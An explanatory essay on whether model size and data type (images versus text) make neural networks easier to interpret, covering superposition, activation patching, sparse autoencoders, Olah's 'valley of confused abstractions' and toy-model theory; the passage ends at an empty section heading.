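# Are Larger Models and Image Models Easier to Interpret? Model Size, Data Type and the Choice of Case Studies

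## What it means for a model to be easy to interpret

Interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internals to learn how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers slightly, over a great many examples, until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so researchers try to work it out afterwards. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that this knowledge will let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and predict what the systems will do in new situations.

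A researcher with six months for an interpretability project must first decide which network to study. It could be an old image classifier, a one-layer language model, or one of the large models that people use every day. An obvious criterion is how easy the network is to interpret. "Easy" has at least four meanings here, and a network that is easy in one sense can be extremely hard in another.

### The networks

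A network receives an image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional network passes small filters over this grid, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Filters in the next layer take those maps as input and respond to larger patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced this process through InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its detectors responds to cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top.

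Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next token. Its two working parts are feed-forward layers, which process information at each token's position, and attention layers, which move information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). For example, to continue "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a model has to bring the name from the start of the text to its end, and only the attention layers can do that. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information in parallel.

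A vision transformer applies the same architecture to pictures. It cuts a picture into square patches and handles each patch as a language model handles a token. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, becomes a sequence of 196 patches. So not every image model is a convolutional network, and a finding about a convolutional network such as InceptionV1 may not hold for the vision transformers that have since taken over much of computer vision.

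### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron, or unit, is a single component whose activation is one number, or one map of numbers in an image model. Some neurons in InceptionV1, called curve detectors, respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. When Olah's team rotated a picture that strongly activated one curve detector, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The team also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

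Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are a problem mainly because they make connections harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can consider individually.

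For this reason, researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". The network often represents it as a direction in its activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. For example, one neuron's activation might go up, another's up half as much, and a third's down. The stronger the pattern, the more strongly the network represents the property.

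In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In the smallest case, one number stores two features, with positive values standing for "French" and negative values for "dog". This works as long as French texts about dogs are rare, since the two signals cancel when both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that a suitable nonlinear readout recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

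Shi and colleagues distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, though people often treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition. If one feature raises the activation of two neurons, and a second feature raises one and lowers the other, both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features. But the two feature directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition. The two neurons provide enough dimensions for both features, but neither feature aligns with a single neuron.

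In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons of InceptionV1, a network he had studied with Olah, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, likewise found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons in feed-forward layers are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. The Information called the research controversial in the headline of its article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly and skip many of the methods the field built to work around them.

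A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour, described as components and the connections between them. The car detector, with its wheel and window detectors, is a small example. Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit of 26 attention heads that handles sentences like the one about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) still counts this circuit as a landmark.

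### How researchers test an explanation

Looking at what activates a component gives only a correlation. To find out what the component does, researchers interfere with it. The crudest way is ablation, in which they remove the component or set its activations to zero and see what the model can no longer do. If a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but fails to once a certain layer is removed, that layer matters somehow. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that the activations contain many facts at once, and zeroing a layer could destroy any of them: that the text is in English, that it makes a statement about a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum.

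Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activations with the saved values. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark, because only the landmark differs between the two prompts. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language.

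The direction of copying also matters. Putting an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a normal activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. Some models also have backup heads, which partly compensate when a researcher disables the usual head. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation alone would have made the original head seem much less important than it was.

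The last tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) applied SAEs to six vision transformers. Five of them represent each image patch with 768 numbers. For these models, the SAE's dictionary had 7,680 entries, of which at most 38 could be active for any patch. A person can then look at the images that activate an entry most and try to name it.

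Researchers can use such tools to check fairly elaborate claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE to trace a path in the model from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that it had not simply memorised the sentence. They also report a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path.

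### Four measures of ease

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This definition is sensible, but it gives no scale for ranking two networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says evaluators should balance faithfulness, human legibility and coverage. An explanation must be faithful, meaning true of the network, to count at all. Even when explanations are faithful, ease can mean how clear the individual components are, what share of the model's behaviour researchers can explain, how much behaviour they can explain in total, or how much work it takes to answer a given question.

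Clarity is the easiest to test on people. Colin and colleagues showed participants pictures that activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it responds, and then asked them either to click on the place in a new picture where the feature would respond or to describe the feature in words. They analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled pictures, but DINOv2 came last of the six models both on the clicking task and on how similar different people's descriptions were.

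A model can have clear components and still not be explained. An SAE leaves something out whenever it rewrites an activation, so a dictionary full of legible entries can still omit much of what the network computes. One way to see how much is to replace the original activations with the SAE's versions and let the model run on. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. Sharkey and colleagues report that the model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. This figure converts an error rate into compute. Late in training, it takes a great deal of compute to reduce error slightly, so a small increase in error looks like a large loss of compute. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 10% of GPT-4 has been explained, but it does measure coverage, which can't be done by looking through pictures of individual components.

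In the Dallas study, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure can also be misread, because it is a success rate per prompt, not a measure of how much of the model they understood. They write that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, an online discussion about whether models become harder or easier to interpret as they grow, touches on the difference between understanding a large share of a model's capabilities and understanding a large number of them. One commenter suggested that researchers may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, because it does very little, but could still understand more capabilities in a bigger model.

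In a hypothetical example, researchers have explained 60 of the 100 behaviours in model A and 600 of the 10,000 behaviours in a larger model B. Model B is harder to interpret in the sense that they have explained a smaller share of its behaviours, 6% rather than 60%. They have still learned more from it, because they have explained ten times as many behaviours. The number of unexplained behaviours is also higher, at 9,400 rather than 40, and that may matter most to anyone who wants assurance that a model contains nothing dangerous.

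The example also hides the difficulty that behaviour has no natural unit. Naming the capitals of American states could count as one behaviour or as fifty, and a researcher can raise the explained share at will by dividing the behaviour already explained more finely. Shares and totals are comparable between two models only when both models' behaviour is divided up by the same rule.

Another measure is the effort needed to answer a single question about a model, ignoring everything else in it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) put this at a few hours of human effort per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. At three hours a prompt and a success rate of one in four, our researcher would end up with roughly 80 decent partial explanations, all of short prompts. This rough estimate assumes that somebody else has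 already built and trained the tools. That is a large assumption, because an SAE usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, and each layer needs its own.

The amount of work it takes to interpret a model is changing. Circuit analysis has typically required substantial time and several researchers, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which describes an AI agent that proposes hypotheses about each component and designs experiments to test them. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, software increasingly locates circuits, but it is still mostly people who explain what the circuits do. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations directly into readable text, partly because the output of SAEs and similar tools is itself so complex.

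Two of the largest teams have also changed which measure they care about. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of breaking whole models down into understandable parts to questions that safety work raises now, such as why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. For a question like that, the share of the model explained hardly matters compared with whether and how soon someone can get an answer. Researchers also lose much of their choice of which model to study, since the incident happened in one particular model and a smaller one may not reproduce it.

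### Size, and the smallest useful model

All four measures require a comparison, usually between networks of equal size. Model size here means the number of parameters, but networks of equal size can do different amounts of arithmetic. In a convolutional network, a grid of 25 weights may connect two detectors. The network reuses those weights at every position in the image, so it does a lot of arithmetic with a modest number of parameters.

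Equal size can also mean very unequal usefulness. The smallest useful model is the smallest model of a given kind that does a stated task at a stated level. A second invented example shows what difference this makes. Say that a good photograph classifier needs 10 million parameters, and that researchers can explain 30% of what it does. A language model with 10 million parameters has learned little more than common phrases, and they can explain 80% of that. At equal size, then, the language model is easier. But suppose the stated task for language is answering everyday questions correctly, and the smallest model that manages it has a billion parameters, of which researchers can explain 5%. Compared at the point where each does its job, the image model is easier, 30% to 5%. Nothing about either network has changed between the two comparisons. (Real sizes, and whether they favour image models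 in this way, are a matter for later.)

The stated level is hard to set across tasks because no common scale compares skill at sorting photographs with skill at answering questions. Human performance can be a misleading standard. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a model 1% of the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, outperforms people at predicting the next token of a text. A very small language model is already superhuman by that standard, yet few people would want it as an assistant. The smallest useful model therefore depends heavily on the task, and a comparison that doesn't state the task has little meaning.

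Model size is also distinct from the amount of training data, training compute (the total arithmetic used in training) and capability (how well the trained model performs). Developers usually increase all four together, so an apparent trend with size in a set of commercial models could be a trend with any of them. The GPT-4 result above, for example, is about compute, and a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute could be much smaller, or the same size but trained on much less text.

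Some comparisons do separate the effect of size from the effects of training method and architecture. Five of the six vision transformers that Colin and colleagues tested have the same basic size. Of these five, the one trained on labelled photographs scored 86 out of 100 on the clicking task, where chance is 50, and the four trained with newer and more general methods scored between 71 and about 80. The sixth model was smaller but was also trained on labels, and it scored 80.3, slightly above those four. Training method evidently mattered at least as much as size. Architecture may matter as much too. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements to InceptionV1, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

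The evidence on capability is weaker than the title *Capability ≠ Interpretability* suggests. Colin's team found no significant correlation between the clarity of a model's features and its performance on any of three vision tasks, but with six models, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. On two of the tasks, classifying pictures and marking out the objects in them, every estimate was negative, and the strongest was −0.77, so the more capable models tended to have less clear features. The data show that better performance does not automatically make features clearer, but six models are too few to rule out that it makes them less clear.

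## What practitioners report about image and language models

Many interpretability researchers have an opinion on whether larger models are easier or harder to understand, usually based on years of looking inside networks rather than on controlled comparisons. The best known is that of Chris Olah, whose team studied the detectors in InceptionV1. He drew it as a curve for a talk in about 2017, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub (2019), published the curve in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah commented on it that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

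### Olah's curve

The curve plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is, with no units on either axis. It starts high, with very simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Such models are easy to read. If a model of house prices multiplies floor area in square metres by 3,000, each extra square metre adds 3,000 to the predicted price.

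With somewhat stronger models, the curve drops into the "valley of confused abstractions". An abstraction is a general concept, such as "wheel" or "dog", that a model forms from many inputs. Olah's theory was that models in the valley lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match the real thing. For example, a small network with no room for the concept "dog" might detect dogs by adding up brown texture, grass in the background and two dark round patches. That would be right often enough for the network to learn it, but a researcher looking for a dog detector would find only components that don't correspond to any word.

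Stronger models can represent the real concept, so the curve rises again and peaks at "crisp abstractions" around human-level performance. Olah expected it to fall again after that, as models used concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien. In the comments on Hubinger's post, he described these as abstractions that are extremely useful once internalised but take more and more effort to understand. He guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human player, already had some. He added that even from ordinary image classifiers, he had learned more than he needed to know about telling dog breeds apart.

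Hubinger suspected that the final fall in interpretability occurred only because the human examining the model was unaided, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up. Even without that help, he thought the curve was good news for safety, because models would be getting easier to interpret just as they approached human level.

### The observations behind the curve

Olah later described what he had seen in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*. His list starts with a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Without a hidden layer, the classifier is easy to understand because each of its ten outputs is a weighted sum of the pixels. A researcher can draw the weights for "0" as a picture and see that ink in the middle counts against it. Adding one hidden layer puts a row of neurons between the pixels and the outputs,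 and Olah found this model very hard to understand.

Larger convolutional networks, trained on the same digits or on tiny photographs, were perhaps slightly easier to interpret, since some of their filters looked sensible. AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012, was noticeably more interpretable and had quite a few neurons that people could understand. InceptionV1, from 2014, seemed even clearer.

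Olah described all of this as qualitative and unsystematic. He asked people not to take the graph too seriously, since even in 2017 he had meant it only as a vague intuition. He also suggested several explanations for the pattern, including superposition and the possibility that it was specific to the vision models he was studying.

The list is weak evidence about size. Architecture, training data and capability all change between the models, and the last step is to a smaller model, from AlexNet with about 60 million parameters to InceptionV1 with only about 7 million. If InceptionV1 really is clearer, a higher parameter count can't be the reason. Better design might be, which would fit Cammarata's results from improving InceptionV1's design. This is still consistent with Olah's curve, because its horizontal axis is strength rather than model size, and InceptionV1 is the more accurate classifier.

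Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, doubted the image evidence altogether. One common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search for the image that activates it most. Filan pointed out that when the search is wide enough, it produces bizarre, unrecognizable images, which suggests that researchers don't know what the neuron represents. He also argued that a network could use human concepts without those concepts being easy to find. People understand each other's concepts, for example, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan acknowledged that Olah's team had since learned something real by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, but he did not expect that approach to scale.

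There is better evidence for the bottom of the valley. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) describe their team's early work at Anthropic on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. They began with small digit classifiers because they expected these to be easier than language models. The team tried various algorithms on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many of the resulting features looked interpretable. Each matched one way of drawing a particular digit, and a feature for "0" raised the probability of the answer "0".

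The team could not establish that these were the network's own features rather than clusters of similar pictures. They had hoped to find an "elbow", a dictionary size beyond which extra entries stop helping much, because it would hint at the true number of features, but they found none. To reproduce the activations accurately, they needed either many active entries per picture or about as many entries as there were pictures in the dataset. A dictionary of that size is close to a list of the pictures themselves. They eventually gave up on digits and went straight to language models, where they had more success.

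The team asked readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting. The failure is still some evidence, because the researchers expected the opposite and had good tools. They also saw it as part of a wider pattern, in which the field had worked out portions of InceptionV1 and of a one-layer transformer but had made little progress on the feed-forward layers of small but real networks. They suggested that small models may be pathological and have no crisp abstractions to find.

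### Nanda's objection

The one-layer transformer doesn't fit that suggestion well, because it is also a small model. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the valley exists in language models. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". Olah had found tiny image models hard to interpret, but later work had found tiny transformers fairly easy.

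Olah agreed that language was quite different from vision, and thought superposition was the main reason. Another participant had found that a tiny model trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, was very clean inside. The participant guessed that discrete inputs such as tokens encourage tidy, logical algorithms, while an image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

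The person who started the discussion replied that Nanda's observation might fit the curve. One-layer transformers could be at the simple end, near linear regression, with today's large language models still in the valley. Someone else put the simple end at models that only count words and ignore their order, and thought every language model since had gone deeper into the valley.

This reply explains why large language models are harder to interpret than tiny ones, but not why small language models are easier than small image models. A digit classifier with one hidden layer is about as simple as a neural network gets, yet it is already very hard to interpret. A one-layer transformer is fairly easy, even though it also has attention and is arguably more complicated. So if both kinds of model have a valley, the one for language must begin later. Nanda's contrast between the two kinds of data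 holds even if he is wrong to doubt the valley.

It is also difficult to say what could refute the reply, because a curve that falls, rises and falls again, with no units, can fit almost any series of results. If a larger model is harder to interpret, it is on the first fall, and if it is easier, it is on the rise. If it is stronger than people and harder to interpret again, it is on the second fall, the alien stretch.

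Hubinger's version did include one testable claim, that the rise comes before human level. A language model that reached human level and was still full of confused concepts would count against it. But the person defending the curve noted that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects, so "human level" isn't a single point for language models. Models have become far more capable since then, and anyone who still places them in the valley should say how capable a model must be to leave it.

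A testable version of this reply would need a fixed measure of clarity, a family of models that differ only in size, and a stated level of capability by which clarity must have started to rise. If clarity kept falling past that level, the reply would be wrong, provided that researchers could tell confused concepts from alien ones. Olah's remark about effort suggests a way to tell them apart. Someone who studies a crisp but alien concept for long enough should become able to predict when it will activate, whereas more study of a confused concept should mostly turn up more exceptions.

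The discussion does contain a more concrete conjecture, that GPT-2 was too small to grasp fully that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, and that a bigger model would have a single, crisper concept. Olah and colleagues later reported that in models with billions of parameters, many features respond to the same concept, such as uniqueness, across many languages. One would hope to find this kind of abstraction on the way out of the valley, but the team did not compare these models with small ones.

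People may disagree partly because they measure ease differently. Olah ranks InceptionV1 above AlexNet because its neurons are clearer, while Nanda could well have been thinking of how much of a one-layer transformer a person can work out. If so, both could be right about the models they describe.

### Do techniques work better on larger language models?

In late 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published an update on his research plans and argued that the field should mostly study image models, because pixels are closer to the physical world than words are. One commenter objected that interpretability researchers reportedly find that more techniques work on bigger and smarter language models, and give more signal there, presumably because such models have more structured representations. A second commenter found this far from obvious and would "weakly bet" that larger models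 are harder to interpret, even apart from having more capabilities to study. Somebody asked for a concrete example of a technique that works better on larger models, but nobody in the thread gave one.

A third commenter thought that interpretability works best on mid-sized models. Models below roughly the level of GPT-2, in this view, are too primitive to think in anything like a human way, so the usual intuitions fail and the findings may not carry over to larger models. Models above the middle range take more time and computing power to study, and SAEs have to grow with them. The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space also grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a wider model has room for vastly more features, which may also be more complex or finer-grained. The commenter offered this as a personal view, not the consensus of the field.

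Another reader pointed out that the first two positions are compatible, just as climbing equipment can work better on big cliffs even though small cliffs are easier to climb. For example, activation patching can trace how a model gets from "Colosseum" to "Rome" only if the model can produce that answer. The technique therefore works on the larger model in the sense that it returns a result, although that result may cover a tiny part of what the model does.

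People in these exchanges use the word "interpretable" loosely, as their differing views of GPT-2 show. The third commenter put it at the lower edge of the range where interpretability goes well, while the valley discussion suggested it was near the very bottom of the valley. One judgment was mainly about whether findings would transfer to larger models, and the other was mainly about whether the model's concepts were clear.

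### How far to trust these impressions, and what has changed

Experienced researchers notice things that nobody has thought to measure, and a surprise like the failure on digits can change what a whole team works on. But impressions alone can't separate the effect of size from the other things that vary between models, including how long someone has studied them. People who have studied InceptionV1 for years will probably find it clearer than a network they started on last week. A feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, as Colin's team found with their participants. There are also fewer independent sources here than documents, because Olah drew the curve, supplied the list of observations and helped write the notes on digit classifiers.

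Olah was optimistic about scale, but with reservations. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. That is at least two million times as many. He hoped that large models might become easier to understand in some ways, and that recurring patterns would reduce the work. For instance, if a network contains the same detector at many angles, a researcher can understand it once and then account for all the copies.

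He also described a case that looks like the rising part of his curve. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, had neurons far more abstract than any his team had seen in a vision model. One responded to the colour yellow, to a picture of the written word "yellow", and to the written words "lemon" and "banana". It isn't clear that the model's strength was the cause, because CLIP learned from both text and images, and the kind of data could explain the difference equally well.

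More recent accounts disagree. According to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the field was confused and miserable again by 2024–2025. Methods that had succeeded on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results. This summary is second-hand, but it agrees with Nanda's view that small models are easier to interpret. Cammarata, by contrast, claims that most neurons are understandable even in the largest models. If he is right, single neurons have stayed understandable well past the point where Olah expected concepts to become alien.

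In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda marvelled at a different advantage of language models, which is that people can monitor them by reading the reasoning they write out in English before they answer. Image classifiers don't produce such reasoning. The written reasoning is part of the model's output, so a language model could be easy to monitor in this way even if its internals are very hard to interpret. Nanda called this way of monitoring models "so convenient" but also very fragile, and warned developers against doing anything that would make the reasoning impossible to monitor.

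## Why size and data type could matter: theory and toy models

In *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah listed five main possible causes of his curve: weak models relying on messy rules of thumb, overfitting, superposition, overfitting that makes superposition worse, and peculiarities of vision. He suspected a mix of several. These causes lead to different predictions. For example, if small models are messy because they are weak, larger ones should be clearer, but if the cause is superposition, they may not be.

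### Rules of thumb and overfitting

The first candidate explanation is the original idea behind the curve, that weak models have no room for the real concepts. If so, models should become easier to interpret as they become more capable, until the concepts fit. The idea may also explain why tiny language models are easier to interpret than tiny image models. Some useful rules about text, such as "after 'Barack' comes 'Obama'", are short enough for a one-layer model to learn exactly, while recognizing a dog from pixels takes a longer rule.

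Overfitting means memorising particular training examples instead of learning what they have in common. Olah suggested that photograph classifiers might be easier to interpret than digit classifiers because photographs are a harder dataset, which leaves less room for extreme overfitting. If so, interpretability depends on a model's size relative to its training data. A larger model trained on the same data should be harder to interpret, and a tiny language model trained on billions of words should be fairly easy to interpret, because it is too small to memorise them.

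Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, studied what memorising does inside language models. They trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each, typically 90% unique text and 10% repeats of a small sample. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, it performed almost as badly as one with 340 million. Both fewer and more repeats did less harm. The team suspects that in the middle range the model can memorise the sample, but only by using much of its capacity.

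Repeated data disproportionately damaged induction heads, two-head circuits that continue patterns the model has already seen in the text. With 3% repeated data at the worst rate of repetition, models copied a passage as poorly as models a third of their size. Their overall performance fell much less, by the equivalent of losing at most 15% of their size. So memorising weakened one of the tidier known mechanisms in language models. The experiment did not test whether people found the damaged models harder to understand.

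It does support the idea that size matters relative to data. With about 120 repeats, models below 100 million parameters lost almost no performance, while larger ones performed well below what was expected for their size.

### A toy model of superposition

Superposition has the most developed theory of the five. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to store. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

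h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The bias b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the loss, which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. In a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds, floppy ears would be a very important feature.

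The team gave one such network five features and only two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A smaller case, with two features, one number to store them in and no bias, shows why sparsity matters so much. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1.

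The network could drop the second feature. It then makes an error whenever that feature is active. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected loss is Ip/3. Or the network could store the features in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. If only one is active, the ReLU recovers it perfectly. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each comes out wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

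Sharing therefore causes less loss than dropping when p < 2I/(1 + I). If the features are equally important, the loss from sharing is p times the loss from dropping, or a tenth as much when each feature is active 10% of the time and a thousandth when each is active 0.1% of the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below about 0.18. The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, but the loss from sharing is proportional to p², because sharing does harm only when both features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found a sharp switch of the same kind in trained networks.

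The network can also store a blend of the two features. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, commenting on the paper, solved this two-feature case exactly and found that when both features are common and important, the network may do this by pointing them in nearly the same direction. Elhage's team similarly found that when two features usually appeared together and there was room for only one, the network stored their sum.

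Such a blend looks much like one of Olah's confused abstractions. Fur, ears and eyes are common in photographs and tend to appear together, so a small image model might well merge them, whereas a small language model could store its rarer features in superposition or leave them out. Such merging would explain why tiny image models are so hard to interpret, but this is a conjecture from toy models that needs testing on real ones.

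### Why text should lead to more superposition

Olah attributed the difference between language and vision to superposition because the features of language models seem to be much sparser. Many facts come up very rarely in text. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models have learned facts about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. By the calculation above, a model loses almost nothing by representing two such people in the same dimension.

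Image features are sparse too, since most positions in a picture contain no curve or dog's head. But edges, colours and textures are far more common in images than mentions of any particular person are in text, and several can occur in the same place. At the extreme, a system that encodes fine and coarse patterns in a picture has to handle white noise, which contains all of them at once.

Features that can never occur together are the easiest to superpose. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is present and the model must not mistake it for the other, from simultaneous interference, where both are present. Toy models tolerate a lot of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference. If two independent features are each active 10% of the time, exactly one is active in 18% of inputs and both are active in 1%. If each is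 active 0.1% of the time, exactly one is active about 2,000 times as often as both. Simultaneous interference is impossible between features for particular word sequences, because the same two words can't be both "New York" and "Los Angeles".

Language models may also have more to represent. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the number of possible outputs with the number of dimensions a model computes them from. ResNet-18, a small photograph classifier, has 1,000 categories and 512 dimensions, or about two categories per dimension. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has more than 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 tokens per dimension. These ratios depend partly on how people set up the tasks, and an image model may use far more features internally than it has categories. *Exploring Superposition and Interference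 in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) treats interference as a problem in image models too, specifically in the narrow layers of small networks. It tries to limit the interference but not remove it entirely, because removing it would hurt performance.

Some evidence comes from real networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. In language models, the first feed-forward layer is often extremely polysemantic. Elhage's team suggests that this layer may distinguish between meanings of a token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each such case would be very rare. Both observations fit the theory, but the team already knew about them, so they are weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are understandable even in enormous models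 is hard to reconcile with the theory.

Olah's fourth explanation is that overfitting could make all this worse. A detector for a single training picture is about as sparse as a feature can be. In MNIST, it would be active on one of the 60,000 training pictures. Such detectors can be superposed with very little interference, and a network that memorised its data would contain many of them. This could be why Olah's team found no compact dictionary for its digit classifiers. If so, more training data should make a model easier to interpret by reducing both memorisation and the superposition that comes with it.

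### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly so. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide. For two random directions, the squared overlap averages 1/d, so the typical overlap is about 1/√d. That is 0.036 in GPT-2 small, where d is 768, and 0.009 in GPT-3, where d is 12,288.

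If we pick N directions at random in d dimensions, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than some limit ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is at most N²exp(−dε²/2). If N is smaller than exp(dε²/4), this expected number is less than one, so there must be some set of N directions in which no pair exceeds the limit.

With ε = 0.2, this guarantees room for at least roughly 2,000 directions in a model with d = 768, and 10⁵³ in one 16 times as wide (d = 12,288). Cleverer arrangements may fit more.

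No model could use 10⁵³ features, because interference adds up. If 50 features in random directions are active at once, each with strength 1, a later layer checking for an absent feature picks up 50 small overlaps with random signs, which add up to about √(50/d). That is 0.26 at d = 768 but only 0.06 at d = 12,288, compared with 1 for a real signal. If every overlap were 0.2 with the same sign, the total would be 10, ten times the strength of a real signal. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that keeping each pair of directions well separated doesn't guarantee that a model can read back their sums.

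A wider model can therefore store the same features more cleanly, or store many more of them. In a hypothetical example, the smaller model has learned 7,680 features, ten for each dimension. If the larger model learns the same 7,680, it can give each feature its own dimension and needs no superposition. If it learns 1.2 million, it has about 100 per dimension and is ten times as crowded as the smaller model. Which model stores its features more cleanly depends on how many features the larger one learns, as well as on its width.

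### Superposition as models grow

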